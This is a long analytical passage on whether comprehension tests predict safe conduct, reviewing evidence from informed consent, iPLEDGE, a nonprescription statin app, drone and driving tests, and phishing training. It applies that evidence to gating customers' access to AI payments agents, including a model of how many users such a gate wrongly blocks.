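Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent. In real studies, better-written forms raised understanding scores by 0.57 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included zero. The average gain across all the trials of such forms was 1.73, but most of that evidence came from people imagining that they were joining a study. Multimedia presentations had no clear effect.

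Longer discussions helped more consistently, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The review's abstract gives it as 0.53 standard deviations, while its results section gives 1.03. In one trial with 230 cancer patients, those who also spoke with a nurse by telephone scored 83%, against 66% for the others. A group discussion for parents in India made no difference compared with individual counselling.

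There is little good evidence on tests with feedback, in which people hear what they got wrong and may have to answer again. Flory and Emanuel's 2004 review found promising results, but Nishimura and colleagues' review excluded most of the studies that produced them because they weren't properly randomised. Often only the people who failed took the test again, so there was no fair comparison. Three randomised comparisons remained, but Nishimura's review could not combine their results as published. In the largest, with 100 elderly volunteers, the group that repeated the quiz up to three times if they made mistakes scored 89%, against 69% for the rest. In the other two, with 24 and 32 patients with mental illness, scores rose from 57% to 67% or 68%, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

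Campbell, Susser and colleagues (2017), in *Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process*, tested feedback on a much larger group, 528 South Africans with schizophrenia and 528 without, who were joining a genetics study. A nurse explained the study in Xhosa, asked the UBACC questions, corrected any mistakes and repeated the questions they had missed. At first, 55% of the people with schizophrenia and 33% of the others scored below the pass mark of 14.5. After one round of correction, those figures fell to 7% and 2.5%, and everyone passed within four rounds. Allowing only one attempt would have excluded 462 people who passed within the hour.

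It is less clear how much they learned, because there was no comparison group and people answered the same questions minutes after hearing the answers. New questions about the same facts would have made a harder and fairer test. Scores also seem to have depended on the nurse. After allowing for other differences, first scores were 3.4 points higher among people who saw the nurse with the best results than among those who saw the nurse with the worst. The gap between people with and without schizophrenia was only 1.5 points. The nurses both explained the study and marked the answers, so some may have been better teachers and others more generous markers.

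Teach-back combines a test with a conversation. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* (2025), doctors gave hospital patients a one-page summary, talked them through it and answered questions. About 10 to 15 minutes later, they asked the patients to explain it back. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study in Romania, recommends teach-back because patients' ratings of their own understanding didn't match their test results. Nishimura and colleagues don't estimate the effect of teach-back separately, so their results for longer discussions and for tests with feedback are the nearest guide to its likely effect on consent.

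Recent trials give little support for using video. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) tested three videos, featuring a doctor, a patient and an animation, on nearly 900 people, and none improved on text alone. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025) reports the same average score, 25.4, for young people who watched a video and for those who went through the usual process.

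Rewriting the text can still help. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 American adults one of three forms for the same stroke trial. People who read the original 21 pages got 65.7% of the questions right. A 14-page version in simpler language raised this to 79.3%, but the score was only 69.3% with a three-page version, so cutting too much can reduce understanding. The participants were only imagining that they might join the trial. About 95% of them felt well informed, with little difference between the forms, so a provider can't tell which explanation works by asking users whether they understood it.

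These trials all measured what people knew, mostly soon after they had learned it. Tam and colleagues didn't examine what participants did later, and Nishimura and colleagues looked only at whether people enrolled and were satisfied. Chaisson and colleagues cite a 1995 study of comprehension and retention among drug users recruited for an HIV vaccine trial, but staying in a trial is a poor measure of good judgement because someone who understands the risks may have sound reasons to leave.

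The Botswana trial could have provided better evidence. Participants were supposed to visit the clinic every month for three years, and the quiz excluded so few people that nearly everyone with a low first score joined the trial. Comparing first scores with missed visits or untaken pills would have shown whether the quiz predicted participants' behavior, but Chaisson and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

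## Deciding what happens after a wrong answer: medicines and drones

When volunteers in Botswana failed their quiz, a nurse explained the study to them again. The trial's staff could also have sent them home at once, or let them join anyway. Suppose the bank customer fails a test about her payments agent because she believes it ignores instructions in emails. Her bank has several possible responses:

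| Response | Effect on safety | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Deny her the agent | Prevents accidents if the test was right about her | Shuts her out even if she would have been careful |
| Make her wait a week | Puts off impulsive users but teaches them nothing | Costs time, which matters most to people in a hurry |
| Explain the mistake and ask again | Helps if she remembers the explanation and acts on it | Nearly everyone gets in eventually |
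| Limit payments to $20 a week | Caps the loss even if she learns nothing | Gives her part of what she wanted |
| Warn her and let her proceed | Helps only if she heeds the warning | Shuts nobody out |

What the company does after a wrong answer can matter as much as the pass mark. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 240 people failed at the lower pass mark, and half of them would have used the system safely. Turning them all away leaves 80 unsafe users among those admitted. If the company instead explains their mistakes, and 90% of both the safe and the unsafe applicants pass a second test, only 12 safe users remain blocked. But if the explanations change nobody's behaviour, the number of unsafe users admitted rises to 188, almost as many as with no test. If the explanations make half of the newly admitted unsafe users careful, the number is 134. Corrections raised quiz scores in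 consent research, but those trials didn't measure behaviour, so it is hard to say which figure is more realistic.

### Isotretinoin and the iPLEDGE programme

Isotretinoin is a drug for severe acne that other treatments, including antibiotics, haven't cleared. It can cause life-threatening birth defects if taken during pregnancy. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requires the drug's manufacturers to run a safety programme called iPLEDGE. Since 2005, Americans have been able to get isotretinoin only through this programme, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS*. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* reports that SMART, an earlier and looser programme, had limited success in reducing the number of pregnancies exposed to the drug.

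Doctors, pharmacies, wholesalers and all patients, including men, have to register in one database. The rules are strictest for women who could become pregnant. Before treatment, a woman in this group must sign a consent form, take two pregnancy tests and either agree to use two forms of contraception, starting at least 30 days before her first capsule, or declare complete abstinence. Under the original rules, her doctor then had to repeat the pregnancy test, counsel her again and record her contraceptives every month. She also had to record them herself, and the two entries had to match. Her pharmacist needed authorisation from the system to fill each prescription, and she had seven days to collect the medicine.

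Patients also answer monthly comprehension questions, but FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* describes no penalty for a wrong answer. The consequences of missing a deadline are much clearer. A patient whose authorisation expired had to go back to her doctor and start again, and if she missed the first seven-day window, she also faced a 19-day "lockout". A patient who understood every risk could still have lost nearly three weeks of treatment because she was ill when her prescription was ready.

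A fault in the system can interrupt treatment too. In December 2021 the programme moved to a new database, and problems transferring the records locked many users out of their accounts. FDA acknowledged that this disrupted treatment for many patients. A month later, most users had regained access, but much work remained. An AI company that uses a comprehension gate should decide in advance whether people who have already passed keep their access when the system fails.

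FDA has since reduced the delays. In a November 2023 letter, FDA told manufacturers to make the programme less burdensome, and it approved the changes on February 9, 2026. They were scheduled to take effect on August 8, according to dermsquared's *iPLEDGE Changes 2026* (2026). Under the new rules, a patient who misses her seven-day window can repeat the pregnancy test immediately. Doctors can let patients test themselves at home once treatment has begun, but must take steps against misread or falsified results. Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. For patients who can't become pregnant, doctors no longer have to document counselling every month.

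These changes seem sensible, because the patient learned nothing from the 19-day wait and a new pregnancy test provides the information that matters most. None of the changes FDA lists concerns the comprehension questions.

### Did iPLEDGE prevent pregnancies?

*Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies during treatment in the United States between 2006 and 2017. The pregnancy rate peaked at 0.65% in the US programme's first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5% a year.

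Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE did better than SMART. The European paper concludes that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce exposure. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports a significant reduction, citing a study of women at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, from March 2004 to February 2008. That study covered 9,912 courses of treatment but only 29 exposed pregnancies. If the courses were evenly divided between the two programmes, the pregnancies would have had to split at least 21 to 8 for a standard statistical test to find a significant difference. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement, and a few more pregnancies could have changed its result.

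The same review describes an analysis of American prescription claims from 2004 to 2008. Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began, which would reduce the number of exposed pregnancies even if no patient became more careful. Contraceptive use alongside the drug rose slightly at first, but the overall pattern did not change significantly. If the monthly questions and counselling had greatly changed patients' behaviour, contraceptive prescriptions would probably have risen more, although prescription records don't show condom use.

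Canada's programme offers a rough comparison because it is voluntary. It asks for written consent, two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two reliable forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a paper about media coverage of drug research, summarises the results for 59,271 Canadian patients. There were 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. The later American rates are equivalent to 3 to 5 per 1,000. The two countries counted pregnancies differently, and the American figures may leave out pregnancies that patients never reported. Even so, there is little sign that the stricter American programme has a large advantage.

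None of this evidence shows what effect the comprehension questions have. The student who answers them also takes pregnancy tests, talks to her doctor, records her contraceptives and has to meet a deadline. Any of these might affect her behaviour, and some women may avoid the drug because the whole process is a nuisance. To isolate the effect of the questions, researchers would have to omit them for a randomly chosen group of patients and keep everything else the same.

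Such a trial would have to be enormous because pregnancies during treatment are rare. Suppose the questions reduce the rate from $p_1 = 0.004$ to $p_2 = 0.003$. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 55{,}000$$

Each group would therefore have to be nearly as large as the whole Canadian study. Researchers would need far fewer patients if they measured contraceptive use, which is much more common than pregnancy. An AI company with millions of users could run the larger kind of trial by giving half of its new users a test and comparing how often each group's agents sent money to the wrong person.

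### Medicines without a prescription

Drug companies routinely test the public's understanding when they want to sell a medicine without a prescription. In a label-comprehension study, people read a draft label and answer questions about it. In a self-selection study, they decide whether the drug suits their medical circumstances, and researchers compare their decisions with a clinician's. In an actual-use study, people buy the drug and take it at home.

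In the comprehension studies, a wrong answer counts against the label. If many people misread a warning, the company rewrites it and tests it again. Similarly, if half of an AI company's new users wrongly think they can reverse an agent's bank transfers, the company should probably redesign the payment screen before it blames the users.

At a conference in October 2025, Theresa Michele, who heads FDA's office for nonprescription drugs, said the agency prefers that a company first write a complete label, then improve it through repeated testing, and consider an extra condition of sale only if the label still isn't enough (Hayes 2025, in *Convergence*). She complained that companies tend to pick the warnings they like and ignore the rest. People could score very well on a test based on such a label without being asked about the most important danger.

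FDA finalised the rule allowing this extra condition in December 2024, and it took effect on May 27, 2025. A company can now apply to sell a drug without a prescription if buyers first complete a step such as a questionnaire. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) illustrates this with a fictitious "Drug X". The buyer answers questions on a secure website, and software calculates the risk of a serious side effect, then allows or blocks the purchase. With an ordinary nonprescription medicine, the buyer decides after reading the label.

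Some commenters wanted pharmacists to supervise these sales. FDA refused because supervision would limit access and wasn't necessary for safety. It estimates that buyers would save about $34 per purchase (range $0 to $67) by avoiding a doctor's visit and other costs. Companies must report to FDA when the extra condition fails, for example if a website sells the drug to people who haven't completed the questionnaire.

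A refusal under this rule need not be final. FDA allows companies to sell a prescription version of the same drug alongside the nonprescription one, so a buyer the software rejects can still ask a doctor. A bank could similarly have staff approve payments for customers who fail its test. As of July 2026, however, FDA had not approved any drug with an extra condition of this kind.

### The rosuvastatin questionnaire

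Rosuvastatin, which AstraZeneca sells as Crestor, is a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. The FDA has rejected earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription, largely because companies couldn't show that the right people would choose to take them. Researchers have since developed a web app that asks about medical history, other medicines, cholesterol and blood pressure. The app estimates the user's ten-year risk of heart disease and answers, in effect, yes, no or ask a doctor.

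In an initial study of 500 people, 96.2% received the same answer as a clinician who checked their records and used the same app, according to PACE-CME's *Online self-assessment to test eligibility for nonprescription statin therapy* (2022). This figure is a little flattering, because most of the participants were clearly unsuitable for the drug. The app and the clinician agreed that 458 people were ineligible and that 23 could take it. The errors were:

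- Three people wrongly received permission. Two had answered a question about family history incorrectly, and the third needed a higher dose than the one on offer.
- Fourteen people wrongly received a refusal. Common causes were mistyped laboratory results, wrong answers about family history, and people saying they took a statin when they didn't.
- Two people wrongly received advice to see a doctor.

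So the app was wrong about 3 of the 26 people it approved, or 12%. If the clinician would have approved all 14 people the app wrongly refused, it turned away more than a third of eligible people. Neither problem shows in the overall agreement rate. The app did handle small mistakes well, though. Of the 95 people who got at least one question wrong, 76 still received the correct result.

The larger trial, TACTiC, let people buy the drug and use it for six months. *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin* (Halsey, 2024) reports that 133,744 people responded to advertisements for the trial. Most dropped out or failed an initial screening, and 12,624 completed the questionnaire. The app told 10,332 of these, or 82%, not to use the drug. Of the others, 1,196 joined the study.

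According to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*, each participant then had a video or telephone appointment with a clinician who didn't know what they had entered in the app. The clinician judged their eligibility from verified laboratory results and blood pressure readings, but didn't tell them the decision. People who qualified could then buy up to 90 days' supply, but had to complete a shorter questionnaire before ordering more.

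The app's first decision agreed with the clinician's for 1,085 participants, or 90.7%. PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024) reports that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 88.9%, above the 85% threshold the researchers had set in advance for the trial to succeed. At the end of the six months, agreement was 98.1%. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5%. Serious medical problems occurred in 27 people, but the researchers attributed none of them to the drug.

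The trial defined a correct decision somewhat generously. *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, trials.co's copy of the trial's registration, counts "mitigated" outcomes as correct. These were presumably mistakes the researchers considered acceptable once they knew the circumstances, so exact agreement may have been lower.

TACTiC also doesn't show how many people the app wrongly blocked, because the people it refused never saw a clinician. About 3% of refusals in the earlier study were wrong. If the same was true in TACTiC, the app wrongly turned away about 300 people, compared with 111 participants whose approval or referral didn't match the clinician's decision. AstraZeneca funded the trial, and a company seeking approval has an obvious reason to focus on showing that the people it admits are suitable. But a regulator that wants to improve access should also ask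 for clinicians to assess a sample of the people who were refused.

Unlike most consent research, TACTiC measured what people did after they passed. Pill counts suggest that participants who remained eligible throughout took 95% of their doses, and 93% of them had their cholesterol checked again. However, the trial had no comparison group without the questionnaire, so we can't tell how much the app contributed to these results. Participants also knew that researchers were following them, and three-quarters had a college education or the equivalent. The trial had planned to measure whether people stopped taking the drug when the app told them to, which was the most important test of obedience, but nobody received that warning.

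The app also checks eligibility much more than understanding. Someone can copy the right numbers from a blood test and be approved without knowing what a statin does. The app would rightly refuse a retired cardiologist who already takes a statin, even if she answered every question perfectly. A bank could take the same approach with payments agents by asking a customer how much money she keeps in her account and whether she could cover her rent after a mistaken transfer, then calculating a spending limit. This would protect people who know almost nothing about agents, but it wouldn't help them recognise a fraudulent invoice when an agent asks for approval.

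### Two drone tests

American law requires people who fly drones for fun to pass a safety test, but the test is designed so that nobody who finishes it can fail. It is called The Recreational UAS (unmanned aircraft system) Safety Test, or TRUST. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, writes the content, and outside organisations, including universities and the Boy Scouts of America, offer the test online. They must not charge for it, according to the FAA's *TRUST for Industry*.

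The FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* says that all questions are "correctable to 100%" before the flyer receives a certificate. Drone Launch Academy, a training company, says that people who answer incorrectly are shown why and can try again. The certificate therefore shows that someone finished the test, but not how much they knew when they started. Someone who guesses at a four-option question without repeating a wrong answer needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a person who knew nothing could complete 20 such questions in about 50 attempts.

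The European Union's 2019 drone regulation sets a pass mark of 75% for the basic online exam, or 30 of 40 multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows 24 answers and guesses the other 16, with four options each, has about a 19% chance of passing. Pilots who want to fly certain heavier drones close to people must also practise on their own and pass a second exam. Those who fail the second exam can still fly under the basic rules.

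The European exam is better evidence of knowledge, but a pilot who passes it despite getting the questions about flying near airports wrong could be more dangerous than someone who got them wrong in TRUST and read the correction. A better test would require a minimum score on the first attempt and then correct every mistake before issuing the certificate.

Finding out whether TRUST makes flying safer would be difficult. The organisations that offer it don't keep records of the certificates, and a pilot who loses one has to take the test again. Police and FAA staff can ask to see a certificate, so they could record how many of the pilots they stop have one. But pilots who get a certificate are probably more careful anyway, which would make the test look more effective than it is. Saving people's first answers would be more informative, because researchers could then check whether those who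 got the airport questions wrong were later more likely to fly too close to an airport.

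## Checking whether a pass predicts safe conduct: driving and phishing

Researchers can study drivers more easily than drone pilots, because governments keep records of both driving tests and crashes. To measure a test's predictive validity, they record people's scores and compare them with how those people behave over the next year or so. They may report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if scores are unrelated to conduct and 1 if they predict it perfectly, or as a relative risk. If 12% of people who failed later crash, against 10% of people who passed, the relative risk is 1.2.

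A gate gets in the way of this measurement, because the bank never sees how the customers it turned away would have used its payments agent. It can only compare people who passed, and their scores lie closer together than those of all applicants. Let $\rho$ be the correlation among all applicants, and $u$ the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores and conduct follow bell curves, the correlation the bank sees is:

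$$\rho_{\text{admitted}} = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

When the lowest 20% fail, $u$ is about 0.76, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.40. When the lowest 80% fail, it appears as only 0.26. A company that sets a high pass mark could therefore scrap a good test because the correlation looked weak among the people who passed.

Researchers have several ways round this:

- They can compare people who started just before a test became compulsory with people who started just after, though other things may have changed in the meantime.
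- They can compare high and low scorers among those who passed. This leaves out the worst candidates, so it needs a lot of people.
- Where people may retake the test, they can compare those who passed first time with those who needed several attempts.
- They can record scores without enforcing the pass mark. This gives the clearest answer, but it lets in the people the test was supposed to stop.

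### Written tests and road tests

Some American states have made drivers retake a written knowledge test when they renew a licence in person. In *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, Tefft (2014) used changes in these rules to study the test's effect on fatal crashes. The study covered 46 states from 1986 to 2011 and compared changes among drivers aged 55 and over with changes among those aged 40 to 54. The test made no significant difference at any age. For drivers aged 85 and over, the estimate was a 3% reduction, but the confidence interval ran from a 24% reduction to a 24% increase. No more than four states had such a test in any of the years Tefft lists, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

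By contrast, requiring drivers aged 85 and over to renew their licenses in person was associated with a 31% reduction in their fatal crash rate. Tefft couldn't tell whether this kept unsafe drivers off the road or led safe ones to give up driving too early. The rates were per head of population, so they would fall in either case. A bank that sees fewer mistaken payments after introducing a test should therefore check whether its customers have become more careful or have just stopped using the agent.

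Tefft studied whole states and mostly very experienced drivers, so the results don't settle whether a 17-year-old who knows the rules well drives more safely than one who barely passed the test.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. About 30% failed their first attempt, but 95% eventually got a licence, so the researchers could track the later driving of most people who had failed. Each failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months after licensing and 8% more over the first year, after adjusting for age, time with a learner's permit, and neighbourhood income and education. Among those who passed, each extra error point was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months. Drivers could pass with up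 to 25 points, and a ten-point gap would mean roughly 10% more crashes.

These are modest differences for a test of actual driving. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) suggests this is partly because novices drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and don't speed or pick up their phones. *Accident liability of novice drivers* (West and Hall, 1998) followed 809 learners and found that skill and hours of practice predicted who would pass, while attitudes to breaking the rules were among the measures linked to accidents. An examiner can assess a candidate's ability, but accidents also depend on how the candidate chooses to drive when nobody is watching.

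### Recognising danger on video

Britain added a hazard-perception test to its driving theory test in 2002. Candidates watch clips filmed from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they see a hazard developing, such as a child running towards the kerb. To make a typical test of this kind, designers film ordinary traffic, experts mark the earliest moment at which a hazard becomes predictable, and the designers keep the clips on which experienced drivers do better than novices. In another version, the screen goes blank and the candidate says what happens next, which shows whether they noticed the right hazard in a way that a button press can't.

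*Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) describes most of the main studies that link these tests to crashes. The British study *Cohort II* began with 42,851 learners and happened to span the test's introduction, so its researchers could compare new drivers who had taken the test with those who hadn't. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) compared Australian drivers by how often they had failed. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied people in Queensland who were already driving on provisional licences when they took the test. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) used a virtual driving assessment in Ohio that tested more than spotting hazards.

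| Study | People | Comparison | Crashes in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cohort II* | About 10,000 replies at six months, 3,600 at twelve | Took the hazard test or started before it | 3% fewer |
| *Cohort II* | Those who took the hazard test | Highest or lowest passing scores | 4.5% fewer |
| Boufous and colleagues | 20,822 | Failed at least twice or passed first time | 83% more (95% interval 27–163%) |
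| Horswill and colleagues | Large volunteer sample | Below or above a pass mark the researchers set | 25% more (6–48%) |
| *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* | 16,914 | Worst category or average | 11% higher risk |

The British figures cover only crashes that better hazard perception might have prevented and for which the driver accepted some blame. They are also very uncertain. If a tenth of new drivers have such a crash in their first year, a simple comparison would need about 155,000 people in each group to detect a 3% reduction reliably. Only about half of the drivers answered the six-month questionnaire, and those who did reported their own crashes.

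The Australian figure of 83% is much larger because it compares the best candidates with an extreme group. Raftery and Wundersitz consider this study the best guide because it used official records of both tests and crashes. Men who had failed at least twice had 2.5 times the crash rate, but women who had failed twice showed no increase. All these drivers had eventually passed, so passing did not bring the men who had failed repeatedly level with those who had passed on their first attempt. Similarly, in the Botswana drug trial, people who needed two attempts at the quiz did worse on later quizzes. A bank should record how many attempts each customer needed and perhaps give those who needed several a lower spending limit.

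Horswill and colleagues' 25% figure probably makes the test look a little better than it is, because they chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who had crashed from those who hadn't. A mark chosen to fit one group of drivers usually works less well on another. The same caution applies to Horswill and Wood's finding, from a study of 271 drivers aged 65 and over, that slow responders were 2.32 times as likely to report a crash.

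An American trial of a short hazard-perception course for new drivers found no correlation between hazard scores and police-reported crashes in the following year. The course raised test scores but did not reduce crashes overall. Trained men crashed less than untrained men, while trained women did not benefit. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, called these results encouraging, but a benefit that appears in only one sex needs confirmation. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that if training helps people pass without making them safer, sending people who fail the test to a course could be counterproductive. People can also improve without training. In another experiment, an untrained group responded 0.12 seconds faster on a second test an hour later.

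A longer course did change driving. In a randomised trial that Raftery and Wundersitz describe, learners spent half an hour a week for six weeks predicting hazards, analysing real crashes and practising on the road. About eight weeks after the course ended, dashboard cameras showed less speeding and heavy braking among them than in an untrained group.

The National Academies trial, with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State, suggests checking each part of a test separately. Every ten-point rise in a learner's score on questions about rear-end collisions went with a 20% lower chance of being in the high-risk group. No other section of the hazard test predicted risk. One of several sections may predict risk by chance, so this result needs repeating. Researchers measured risk with a phone app that recorded speeding, distraction and hard braking, and only about two-thirds of the learners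 installed it. Even so, designers could benefit from finding out which questions predict risk and dropping the rest.

A video test probably predicts safe driving better than written questions about rules. Nearly every licensed driver knows that a red light means stop, so such questions can't distinguish between drivers very well. A video comes closer to testing whether drivers act on what they know, because they have to notice a hazard among many harmless things and react in time, as they do on the road. However, none of these studies compares how well the two kinds of test predict the same drivers' crashes.

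An equivalent test for a payments agent might show a bank customer a recording of the agent at work. The agent pays the rent, opens an email about new bank details for the electricity company, and prepares a transfer. The customer has to stop it at the right moment. The recording should include many harmless payments, so that a customer who stops every payment also fails.

### Letting experience build under limits

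Many new drivers must do more than pass a test. Under graduated licensing, they start with supervised practice, then drive alone with restrictions, such as limits on night driving, and gain full rights later. This limits their risk while they are least experienced. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving* reports that crash risk falls steeply in the early months of driving alone, whatever the driver's age, whereas courses taken before starting to drive usually have little or no effect.

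Ohio allows a comparison because its strictest licensing rules apply only to applicants under 18. They must take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Those who wait until 18 can skip all of this. Walshe and colleagues found 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year among people who got their licences at 16, and 180 among those who got them at 18. After adjustment for neighbourhood and test results, the younger group's crash rate was 27% lower in the first two months and 19% lower over the year, although one would expect younger drivers to do worse.

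The rules probably explain part of the gap, but the study can't separate the effects of the lessons from those of the practice or the restrictions. It also counted crashes per driver without measuring how far people drove. People who wait until 18 may differ in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as whether a parent had time to supervise them.

Queensland tightened its graduated licensing in the 2000s, and single-vehicle crashes among novices then fell by 11.5% a year, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*. The state's hazard-perception test was introduced in 2008, during the study's data collection, and may have contributed to the fall. Raftery and Wundersitz think such tests may work mainly by making weak candidates spend longer under supervision. If so, the tests improve safety more through the delay than through their questions,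 at least when candidates use the delay to practise.

A bank could copy this by limiting the agent to $20 a week for three months and raising the limit if nothing goes wrong. It would also see how the customer behaves, which an entry test can't show. But the customer may learn less from experience than a new driver, who gets constant reminders of danger from near misses and other people's horns. After approving forty harmless payments, she may have learned mainly to approve the next one without looking. The bank might have to send her an occasional simulated fraudulent request, much as many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails.

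### Phishing tests at a hospital

A phishing email is meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Employees keep their email accounts whether or not they click, so researchers can observe everyone's later conduct. A licensing test prevents this because people who fail it are not allowed to drive.

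*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950, and each person received one simulated phishing email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive lesson with questions. Each format had a general version and a version about the email they had just clicked on.

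On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After allowing for the type of email and earlier failures, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of people clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

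People ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering a lesson much more than the effect of taking one. A gate could at least require people to finish the lesson.

Among people assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link again than those who had completed none. They may have learned something, or careful people may be more likely to finish a lesson. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who finished the plain advice pages did no better than those who didn't. That is some evidence, but finishing a page only meant clicking a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, which conscientious people may have been more likely to do. To separate the two explanations,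 an employer would have to choose at random who must finish.

The hospital's compulsory annual course is closer to a comprehension gate, since it includes quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. People who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier. This is weaker evidence against the course than it sounds, because a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, since in earlier research that Ho and colleagues cite, scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level after four or five months.

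Other trials disagree about phishing lessons:

- Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees and found that lessons shown after a click could make people more likely to be fooled.
- *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) studied 4,554 employees. Ho and colleagues summarise its result as a small improvement, no larger than the one from emails that merely warned staff about the consequences of failing again.
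- *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that interactive training with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months.

The 52% is a fall over time, and the paper acknowledges that its design did not rule out every other explanation. Failure rates can drop because later emails are less convincing. At the hospital, replacing the holiday email with the password one would have cut failures by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. The trials that compared trained and untrained people over the same months are stronger evidence, and they found small benefits or none. The typical effect on conduct is modest at best, as it is with financial education.

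Even past conduct did not reliably predict later conduct. Hundreds of people at UC San Diego Health avoided seven fake emails and clicked on the eighth. A ten-question quiz is unlikely to identify who will make the next mistake if seven real decisions can't. Repeated failures are more informative. Ho and colleagues cite a study of employees who had failed at least five times in two years. After a mandatory intensive course, these employees still failed more often than others.

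### What a weak correlation means for 10,000 users

To see what these small effects mean for a gate, suppose that 10,000 people apply to use an AI agent, 5% of them would cause harm, and 20% fail the test. Suppose also that test scores and safety both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them.

First, rank the applicants by how safely they would use the agent. The bottom 5%, or 500 people, are the harmful users, and on a bell curve they lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Next, rank everyone by test score. The bottom 20%, or 2,000 people, lie more than 0.842 standard deviations below the average. The gate stops the harmful users who are in both groups, and their expected number is:

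$$N_{\text{stopped}} = 10{,}000 \times \Phi_2(-0.842,\,-1.645;\,\rho)$$

Here $\Phi_2$ is the chance that two bell-curve variables with correlation $\rho$ both fall below the given values. If the correlation is zero, this is 20% of 5%, or 1%, so the gate stops 100 harmful users by luck. The chance rises to 1.66% with a correlation of 0.2 and to 2.92% with 0.5. The rest of the 2,000 users who failed are wrongly blocked.

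| Correlation | Harmful users stopped | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly admitted | Harmful share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 400 | 5.0% |
| 0.08 | 124 | 1,876 | 376 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 166 | 1,834 | 334 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 292 | 1,708 | 208 | 2.6% |

The second row is a rough translation of Horswill and colleagues' result. If a fifth of drivers fail the test, and 12.5% of them crash within a year compared with 10% of those who pass, the correlation is about 0.08 under the same assumptions. It is this low partly because crashes also depend on luck and on other drivers. Still, a new quiz about AI agents would have to predict conduct much better than this established driving test to reach 0.5.

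Whether the gate is worth having depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $L$ be the harm that one wrongly admitted user causes and $B$ the cost of wrongly blocking one safe user. Leaving aside the cost of running the test and anything people learn from it, the gate does more good than harm if:

$$\frac{L}{B} > \frac{N_{\text{blocked}}}{N_{\text{stopped}}}$$

A harmful user must do more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a user does if the correlation is 0.2, but about 6 times as much is enough if it is 0.5.

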